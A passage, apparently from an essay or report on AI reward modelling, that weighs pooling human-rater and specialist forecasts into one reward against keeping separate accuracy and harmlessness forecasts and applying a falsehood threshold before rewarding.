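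There are also good arguments for using a single forecast. Each additional forecast needs its own labels and its own calibration test, and 300 verdicts are far too few to train a model that predicts verdicts on new items. People may also misread multiple forecasts or pick the one that suits them. On an item where 98% of raters and every specialist prefer the same answer, the separate forecasts would be nearly identical. A company that makes only one kind of decision needs only the forecast for that decision.

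The strongest reason for a single number is that the training algorithm needs one reward for each answer. Somebody has to decide how much popularity should count against accuracy, because votes can't settle that. But a developer can keep the forecasts separate until the reward is calculated. In the jailbreak tests, a separate harmlessness score avoided most of the pooled model's failures. A developer could first reject every answer with more than a 10% chance of being false, then reward the rest according to the split. The algorithm would still receive one number, and people could see the 10% threshold and argue for a different one. On the tax item, this rule would reject A however many raters liked it. The rule's main weakness is that the forecast of falsehood depends on specialists' verdicts, which are the most expensive labels to collect.
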